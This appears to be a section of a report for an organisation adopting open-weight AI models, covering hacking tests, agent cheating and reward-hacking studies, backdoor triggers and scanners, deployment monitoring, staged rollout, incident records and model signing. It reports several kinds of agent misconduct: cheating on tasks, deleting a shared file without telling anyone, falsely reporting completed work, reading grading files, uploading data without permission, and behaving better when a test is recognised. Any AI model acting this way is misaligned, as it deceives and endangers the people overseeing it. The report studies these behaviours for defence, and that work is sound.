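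One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can write working attacks for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

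The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

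The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody gives it initial access and tells it to. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had included a path for the attacker to find. The comparison with closed American models also measures skill rather than what a customer can obtain, because the testers had switched off system-level safeguards that the public versions of those models keep on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

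None of this shows whether Kimi K3 is safe to adopt. A model that is bad at hacking could still obey an instruction hidden in a claims letter, or leave an important sentence out of a summary. A company's security team might want a very skilled one to test its own defences. In the formula for expected loss, p × d, hacking skill mainly affects d, the damage, because a hijacked agent with access to an internal network can do more harm if it is good at attacking computers. Estimating p, the probability that somebody hijacks the agent, requires a different test.

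The estimate of d also needs regular revision. UK AISI found in its 2025 evaluations that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and it found smaller gaps in later evaluations.

### Cheating on ordinary work

An agent that cheats in an evaluation may also cheat at work. In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

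| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
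| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. An adopter needs the rate for the exact model it plans to use.

Small differences in the table mean little. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results for each scenario also matter more to an adopter than the average. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and a model that cheated occasionally in all of them could get the same score. An organisation could avoid the first model's weakness by keeping it away from one kind of task, but would have to supervise the second everywhere.

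The ranking also differs for other risks. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hijacking, but attackers succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases, apparently counting any success within 15 attempts. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes them harder for outsiders to check.

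All these rates describe agents in Gray Swan's own environments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses multi-step tasks in which an agent can skip a check, guess the answer from nearby metadata or tamper with the scoring function. It also links tasks into chains to imitate longer jobs, which is closer to the way many organisations use agents.

Agents that work in teams may cheat far more than they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, in which agents saw a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents cheated too, and 34% still cheated when it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

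Vaid's tasks made cheating possible, and with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The absolute rates of cheating may therefore be higher than in most workplaces. The comparison between agents that had and had not seen a cheat is stronger evidence, because Vaid controlled what they saw. An organisation that plans to run agents with a shared record should test them as a team.

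### Irrelevant words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the primary source for the flaw in DeepSeek-R1 that Chimera may have inherited. The security company tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code R1 writes, even when the words have nothing to do with the task. It ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or service could influence the result.

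The team wrote 50 coding tasks and put a short description of the client in the system prompt, for example that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each task five times with each of 120 descriptions and five times with none, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the security of each response from 1 to 5.

With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

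Taken alone, the Tibet result is fairly weak evidence. Each version of the description produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% is 68 responses. If the baseline also comes from 250, a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 1 to 16 points. CrowdStrike also made 120 comparisons with the baseline, and at the usual 5% threshold about six would look significant even if the descriptions had no effect. It does not mention a correction for this. The evidence is stronger because the effects CrowdStrike highlights are for subjects it had reason to suspect, and because a smaller model distilled from R1 showed much the same pattern, often more strongly.

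The scoring is another possible source of error. On 85 responses that a person also scored, the judging model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Errors that are equally common in every condition would usually make a real difference look smaller. But if the word "Tibet" appeared in the code or comments and made the model score more harshly, the results could show a difference that doesn't exist. Rescoring the code with those words removed would help determine whether this happened.

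If the effect is real, its cause is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected its code. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this explanation.

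The evidence of censorship is more direct. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so the refusals had to come from the model itself.

For most adopters, the 19% of responses that are vulnerable without any trigger should matter more than the extra eight points with the Tibet trigger, because the 19% applies to everybody. If the rate is that high without a trigger, the organisation has to review all the code. The Tibet result matters more for the design of tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, an adopter would need about 400 responses in each condition, and it would first have to think of the right condition.

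### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the insurer gives a model n test letters and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so an insurer that handles 200,000 letters a year could still get up to 200 bad summaries.

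The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If the insurer makes its 3,000 letters by changing the names in 30 originals, it has closer to 30 trials, and the bound is nearer 10%. The model also has to behave in the test as it would in use. Models may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could tell test transcripts from real ones with accuracy well above chance.

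Within these limits, clean test results are good evidence against failures that are spread across ordinary inputs. Twenty trials have only about a 1.5% chance of missing a flaw that occurs 19% of the time, which was R1's rate of vulnerable code.

A backdoor is much harder to find this way. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 random tests is

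1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once, assuming it always works when the trigger is present. If it worked only 8% of the time, roughly the rate for the file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, the tester would need about 37 million.

Even these figures are too favourable to the tester, because an attacker doesn't pick triggers at random. A trigger that appears in one in a million inputs is fairly common for a trigger. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and an attacker can choose one that nobody would type by accident.

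The 0.1% bound doesn't help either, because it applies to the mix of inputs in the test. With a backdoor, the failure rate in use is:

(share of inputs with the trigger × failure rate with the trigger) + (share without it × failure rate without it)

In a random test, almost no inputs contain the trigger, so the overall failure rate can be far below 0.1% even if the model fails every time it sees the trigger, as ProjectDiscovery's did. In use, the attacker decides what share of inputs contain it. A claimant who knows the phrase can put it in the next letter, and the failure rate for that letter may be 100%, however many random tests the model has passed.

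### Looking inside the weights

The natural reply is that an organisation with the weights can look for the backdoor directly. Microsoft's scanner, which the company announced in February 2026, is one of the more practical attempts. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting that normally opens a conversation, which often makes it repeat pieces of its training data. It then searches those pieces for possible triggers and checks whether any of them produce the unusual attention patterns and outputs that Microsoft found in backdoored models. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another.)

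The scanner needs the model's files but no original copy to compare them with. It requires no training, and the user doesn't have to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Microsoft tried it on 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger and detected 36 of them, or 88%. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers for most of a smaller group of models that wrote vulnerable code when triggered.

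These are good results from small samples. The true detection rate for backdoors like these could be from about 74% to 95%, and after 13 clean models without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would find about nine of the ten with backdoors and flag about 100 clean ones. An alarm would be a reason to investigate a model, and the organisation could start by testing the model with the recovered trigger.

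A clean scan is harder to interpret, because it is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor Microsoft tested. The scanner works best when the trigger is a piece of text and the response is always the same. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* responds to the length of the input, so there may be no trigger phrase to recover. CertiK's backdoor depends on the hardware. Microsoft's test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, while Chimera has 671 billion. An attacker who has read about the scanner can also try to plant a backdoor without leaving memorised examples for it to find.

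Human auditors can look for a wider range of problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to give a detection rate, and the hidden aim was not a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. But the experiment suggests that auditors' access affects what they find, and most adopters of open-weight models have less access than the three successful teams, because they have the weights but rarely the training data.

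Access to the weights also lets auditors find out what a model would do after somebody changes it. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that tests of inputs and outputs can't assess this risk. It recommends that auditors fine-tune the model as an attacker would and then measure the worst it can do. The institute warns that an attacker can undo current defences against such changes with a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. If an employee or an intruder can alter the insurer's copy, the insurer can't rely much on the original model's refusal rate.

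In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to test models under realistic tampering. They write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this require a lot of both.

Developers can make a model more resistant to malicious fine-tuning by leaving harmful material out of its training data, since a model can't easily produce what it never learned. In a joint study by UK AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was over ten times more effective than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere, and one attempt at filtering was ineffective when other researchers applied it to gpt-oss. Two models may therefore refuse the same harmful requests in a test and differ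 greatly in how easily someone can make them comply. To find the difference, the assessor has to fine-tune both or find out what their developers removed from the training data.

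## What does observation in deployment add?

Observation in deployment shows how a model handles inputs from customers, staff and other software, rather than inputs chosen by testers, while it works with real tools and permissions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can also respond differently to the same input, so it may behave differently later even in a situation that the testers covered.

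### What real use reveals

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. It found 16,118 points where a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that an upload had succeeded. A benchmark that scores only the finished code can miss both kinds of failure.

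In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the deletion of work the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. That number is low partly because people were watching. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3%. An organisation that lets agents work unattended shouldn't expect as little damage.

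The study covers only developers who made their logs public, and it misses every failure they fixed without complaining. A language model graded the damage and matched the human experts' grade only 64% of the time, so the count of eleven is rough.

Large-scale use also reveals rare events. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding-agent sessions run by its staff over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate attack exercises, and none triggered the most serious kind. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, so a trial of a few hundred tasks would probably have produced none. The monitor also caught every case that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, though nobody can count the cases that both missed.

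Behaviour can change over time too. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, while a growing share of their objections concerned broken instructions and false reports. The models, the tools and the developers all changed in that period, so the study can't determine which was responsible.

### Which signals to record

Outputs are the easiest signal to collect. A clerk can find an omission by comparing a summary with the letter, and a code scanner can find vulnerable code like that produced by DeepSeek-R1. Outputs are most useful for detecting accidental flaws, because a bad method can still produce a good result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that had to follow a written policy. The agents breached the policy in nearly 40% of the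 tasks they completed successfully.

Tool calls could reveal hijacking, or a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's. The insurer's model should open a letter and save a summary, so if it also tries to email somebody outside the company, the insurer should investigate, even if the summary is good. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends setting automatic alerts for unusual sequences of calls and repeated failed steps, and having people who know the work regularly read a sample.

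Network connections could reveal malicious code in the model's files, or data leaving the organisation. Data can leave without any attacker being involved. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A model that summarises letters on the insurer's own server needs few connections or none, so any attempt to connect to an address outside a short permitted list would stand out.

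The credentials and files an agent accesses could reveal theft, as in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, or an attempt to find the answers to its own test. An agent's own log may show that it ran a script but not which files the script opened, so Bühler and colleagues recorded activity from the operating system, on 77 tasks that they ran three times each with three models. Among tasks where all three runs passed the usual tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. In a separate experiment, simple rules detected four of five kinds of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs, though 50 runs are too few to show that false alarms would be rare in a busy office.

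If a model starts to accept requests it used to refuse, an update or a round of fine-tuning may have weakened its safeguards. If it refuses only when a letter mentions a certain subject, it may have inherited a restriction like R1's on Falun Gong. The organisation should compare the model's refusals with its tool calls, because *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) documents agents that refused in words but attempted the unsafe action anyway.

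Error and override rates measure how often the system fails and how often a person rejects, corrects or stops its work. They could reveal a faulty compressed copy, an inherited flaw or an unannounced change by the provider of a hosted model. They are also the hardest signals to interpret, because users' behaviour changes too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let it run without approving each step. A rising override rate may therefore mean staff have learned what to look for.

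### Adopting a model in stages

An organisation can collect these signals before the model is able to do much harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends giving an agent more access and independence in phases. For now, it recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The insurer's letters do involve sensitive data, which is a reason for the insurer to move slowly. The guidance sets no pass marks, so the ones below are suggestions.

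In an **isolated trial**, the model works on copies of the organisation's systems, with no real credentials and no route to the internet. Before this stage, the insurer should have scanned the files, checked their hashes and run the tests that match its threats.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a trial like this can reveal. It tested 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks in a simulated company with email-like messages, support tickets and customer records. The simulation recorded and blocked every change an agent attempted. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, most often a false claim about an action or a record. When Slack messages gave misleading information about a support ticket, the models reported the wrong status in 47 of 57 runs.

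The tasks included harmful requests and planted instructions, so 40% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. A low violation rate may also mean that a model gets little done and so has fewer chances to do damage. Nova Pro was among the four models with the lowest violation rates (22% to 24% of runs), but it completed the task correctly in only 30 of about 120 runs.

**Running beside the existing system.** The model now receives live work, but nobody uses its answers. The insurer's clerks write their summaries as before, and the model's versions go into a log. Before this stage, the insurer should see good summaries of old letters, no unexplained attempts to reach files or addresses, and an acceptable result when the model is tested for hijacking. It should also have decided who may read the log.

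That last point matters because real letters contain medical and financial details, and the log holds a second copy of them. Rao and colleagues list privacy as a general barrier to monitoring, because a more detailed log is more useful but also exposes more private information. The insurer could keep counts, tool names and network addresses for a year, and delete the full text after a few weeks unless somebody is investigating it. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs.

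*Owner-Harm* (2026) gives an example with Nous, a program that decides whether to block an agent's actions. Nous ran for more than 11 days beside an older system based on fixed rules and judged 30,204 calls without blocking any. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of them, which shows little about Nous because most calls were harmless and any sensible system would have allowed them. The useful evidence comes from the disagreements, which were 157 calls that only Nous flagged and four that it would have blocked but the older system rightly allowed. Nous then became the main system.

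The developer of Nous reviewed a sample of the 157 while knowing what Nous had decided, which makes it easy to agree with the program. The comparison also misses any harmful call that both systems passed. The insurer could avoid the first problem by giving a senior clerk pairs of summaries without saying which came from the model. It could reduce the second by having the clerk check some pairs that agree. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that only 38.7% of teams with deployed agents had explicitly compared them with an alternative.

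In the **limited permissions** stage, the insurer uses the model's work, but only for a small group of users, and a person approves anything that is hard to undo. Before this stage, the insurer should have at least a month of parallel running, a blind review in which the model does no worse than the clerks, and a shutdown procedure that staff have rehearsed.

Permissions matter more than alerts here, because an agent can do harm before anybody reads the alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an anonymous forum post about an agent that wiped a database in nine seconds. The post is weak evidence that this happened, but the speed is plausible. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) describes a 13-hour disruption at Amazon after its Kiro agent tried to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI, but tighter permissions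 would have helped in either case.

*The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, separating read permission from write permission, and using short-lived credentials. A separate identity keeps an agent's actions distinct in the logs from those of an employee whose account it might otherwise use. Lorica considers most such controls unnecessary when an agent only reads, its mistakes do little harm, and someone can correct its output before anyone acts on it.

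Many organisations stop at about this point. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

**Wider use.** More people use the model, and staff check a sample of its work instead of all of it. Before this stage, the insurer should have two or three months of stable error and override rates, an explanation for every alert, and proof that it can return to the old process within a day. Irreversible actions should still need approval, which adds little work because they are a small share of the total. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and Anthropic often could not tell whether a call had any real effect.

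A long record without incidents does not justify removing these limits, because the logs will not show a backdoor until someone sends its trigger.

Whenever the model version, a prompt or a tool changes, the organisation should again run the new system alongside the old one. Otherwise it can only guess whether the change is an improvement. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies in which 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them.

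### Telling a change from noise

A baseline is a record of normal behaviour to compare later behaviour with. Suppose the insurer processes 1,000 letters a week, and over ten weeks of limited use its clerks override 4% of the summaries. It should then expect about 40 overrides a week, but not exactly 40. If the letters are independent, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2

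About 95% of normal weeks will fall within two standard deviations of the baseline, or between 28 and 52 overrides. A week with 49 is therefore no cause for concern, but one with 62 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the baseline and would very rarely happen by chance.

Two standard deviations is a poor threshold for an alarm, though. If the insurer watches 20 separate signals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, it will get about one false alarm a week, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it would get one about every four months. Practitioners complain about false alarms in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), and one describes the difficulty of "dealing with noisy alerts".

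The stricter threshold misses gradual changes. If the override rate rises to 5%, a typical week has 50 overrides, which stays below the threshold. Over eight weeks, however, the insurer would see about 400 overrides instead of the expected 320. That gap is more than three standard deviations, even after allowing for the uncertainty in the ten-week baseline. The insurer should therefore check weekly totals for sudden changes and eight-week totals for gradual ones.

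The letters are not fully independent. A storm, for example, can bring in hundreds of similar claims, so weeks vary more than the formula predicts. The insurer can use either the spread predicted by the formula or the actual spread over its ten baseline weeks, whichever is larger.

Bühler and colleagues distinguish obligations, such as following the developers' guidance, from prohibitions, such as reading a private key. An organisation has to score obligations over whole runs, but a single recorded event is enough to show that a prohibition was breached. The insurer therefore needs a baseline to assess overrides, but not to assess an attempt to open a password file.

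Once a change is confirmed, finding its cause is often the hardest part. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' accounts, lists isolating the root cause as one of the two most frequently reported difficulties. One easy way to narrow down the cause is to run the same 200 old letters through the system every week. If overrides rise while the results on the old letters stay the same, the new letters or the clerks have probably changed. If the results on the old letters also get worse, the cause is more likely to be the model, the prompt or the software around it.

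Few organisations seem to plan for monitoring AI systems after deployment, even where mistakes can injure people. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

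### Learning from other organisations' incidents

A single insurer may never encounter a failure that a thousand other users of the same model have already seen. It can look for such failures in public databases, of which Rao and colleagues name three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each database has its own criteria. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage.

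An entry in the OECD's monitor shows why an adopter should read the original reports. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes breaches at companies including Hugging Face, but the explanation below it classifies the event as one in which "no direct harm has occurred yet".

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, is narrower and more detailed. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and grades each for overreach and deception. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in any of these cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This supports keeping logs and reading them. But the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, and METR acknowledges that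 much worse ones may have gone unreported.

The catalogue can't be used to judge which developer's models are safest, because its incident counts mostly reflect which developers publish. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer with no entries may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for any.

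Developers can also stay silent about what they find. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 outside researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that this case does not clearly fit either category. Later that month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports.

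An adopter gets the most from such reports by turning them into tests. After reading about the agent that uploaded data to get a web address, for example, the insurer could give its own model a task that requires a citation and monitor its network connections. The insurer should also search for incidents under the names of the models its own was built from, since few people who report a problem with R1 will mention Chimera.

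## How are a model's origins recorded and verified?

An adopter has to identify a model's parents before searching for incidents involving them. The developer's records are usually the place to start. Besides model cards, some developers publish datasheets, which explain how they collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Model cards and datasheets are mostly prose, so software can't easily search or compare them.

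An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and licences that make up an AI system. The idea comes from ordinary software, where companies use component lists to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. If the insurer kept a bill of materials for every model it ran, it could search them for "DeepSeek-R1" the day someone reported a problem with R1.

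### What a bill should contain

Suppose a software supplier offers the insurer a small model trained to summarise claims letters. The bill below is invented, but it has the fields an adopter would need.

| Field | Example entry | Can the insurer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the hashes of the exact files | Partly, by comparing the two models' weights |
| Derivation steps | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then compression to 4 bits | It can repeat the compression if it gets the uncompressed weights, but not the training |
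| Datasets | 20,000 claims letters from two other insurers, version 3 | Only if the supplier shares them |
| Synthetic-data generator | A larger Qwen model wrote 5,000 of the letters | Rarely |
| Teacher model | DeepSeek-R1 wrote the summaries that the model learned from | Rarely |
| Reward model (a model that scores answers during training) | A small Llama model scored the summaries for accuracy | Rarely |
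| Licences | Apache 2.0 for the parent, a contract for the letters | Yes, if the supplier shows the contract |
| Who can update the model | The supplier issues new versions, and the insurer decides when to install them | Yes, if the model runs on the insurer's own servers |

These entries help the insurer decide what to test. For example, DeepSeek-R1 often refused requests that mentioned Falun Gong, so the insurer could check whether the new model leaves such mentions out of its summaries. The entries also have to identify the exact set of files, as a hash does, because "based on Qwen" could refer to many models with different flaws.

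The insurer mostly has to trust the supplier on about half of the fields. A fingerprint, a measurement of a model's weights or outputs used to estimate how closely it is related to other models, can help check the parent model but is much less useful for checking who wrote the training letters.

Two common formats for bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX lists a model as a component and can attach information from its model card. In October 2025, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with their own list of security checks in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025). Both formats had places for a model's name, identifier, version and licence, and SPDX also had places for test results. Neither had proper fields for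 rules on which file formats to load, or for the results of a backdoor scan.

The comparison may be too strict in places. It found no clear place in SPDX for a list of file hashes, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, names SPDX as a possible format for such a list.

### How complete published records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that collects information from a model's public page and scores the resulting bill out of 100. The average score was 54.3.

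That sounds like half-complete documentation, but the scale flatters the models. Every bill got 20 points for required fields such as the format's version number, which the tool fills in itself. The lowest results in the five scoring categories add up to 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the tool's 5% penalty for missing fields, and 46.6 was also the lowest score of any model. The average model was therefore only about eight points above the minimum. The results for individual fields are more informative:

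| Information | Share of bills that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Performance metrics | 0% |

The zeros are probably due more to the tool missing information than to developers leaving it out. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. If the OWASP tool missed all such metrics, it may have missed other information too, and the low figures for limitations and safety could be underestimates. An adopter who generates a bill automatically should therefore also read the model card before treating an empty field as a refusal to disclose.

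The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted include the type of tokenizer but not the parent model, so a bill of materials could score well without helping to trace a model's lineage. Records were better for models with a linked research paper, about 65% of which named datasets, compared with 35% of the rest.

Large developers don't necessarily disclose more than small ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their main sources of data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and the inclusion of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

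Training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which makes inflated scores hard to rule out. Companies that publish their models' weights aren't necessarily open about other subjects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are the basis for many others, averaged only 30 points. Wan and colleagues had to gather the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves, so they may have missed some disclosures. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do.

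### How model signing works

Even a complete bill is little use if it describes different files from the ones the adopter downloaded. Model signing deals with this problem by attaching a cryptographic signature to the files. It works like this:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number that nobody else should have, and publishes the resulting signature next to the model.
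3. The adopter downloads the model and the signature, and obtains the publisher's certificate. This links the publisher's name to a public key, a number that can check the publisher's signatures but can't create them.
4. The adopter decides whether it trusts the publisher named in the certificate, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the manifest.
5. The adopter computes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If even one differs, verification fails.

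Signing one manifest is safer than signing each file separately, because it stops an attacker from combining genuine weights with a genuine tokenizer from another version. Separate hashes in the manifest are also practical for large models, because several processors can compute them at once and an adopter who needs only some of the files can check just those.

NVIDIA, for example, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses an open specification called OpenSSF Model Signing. To verify a model, a customer downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs a free program that checks whether they match.

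Signing can completely remove the risk of a malicious repository altering a model, as CoSAI argues it does, but only if the adopter gets the certificate by a route that the repository doesn't control. NVIDIA tells customers to download its certificate from a server that belongs to the catalogue. An intruder who controlled all the downloads could sign an altered model with a new key and supply a matching certificate. The insurer can reduce this risk by comparing the certificate with a copy from another source, then keeping it for future checks.

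CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as they create it, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Adopters should verify the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. The second check could catch an attack like Lazarus, which changes weights already in storage.

### What a valid signature proves

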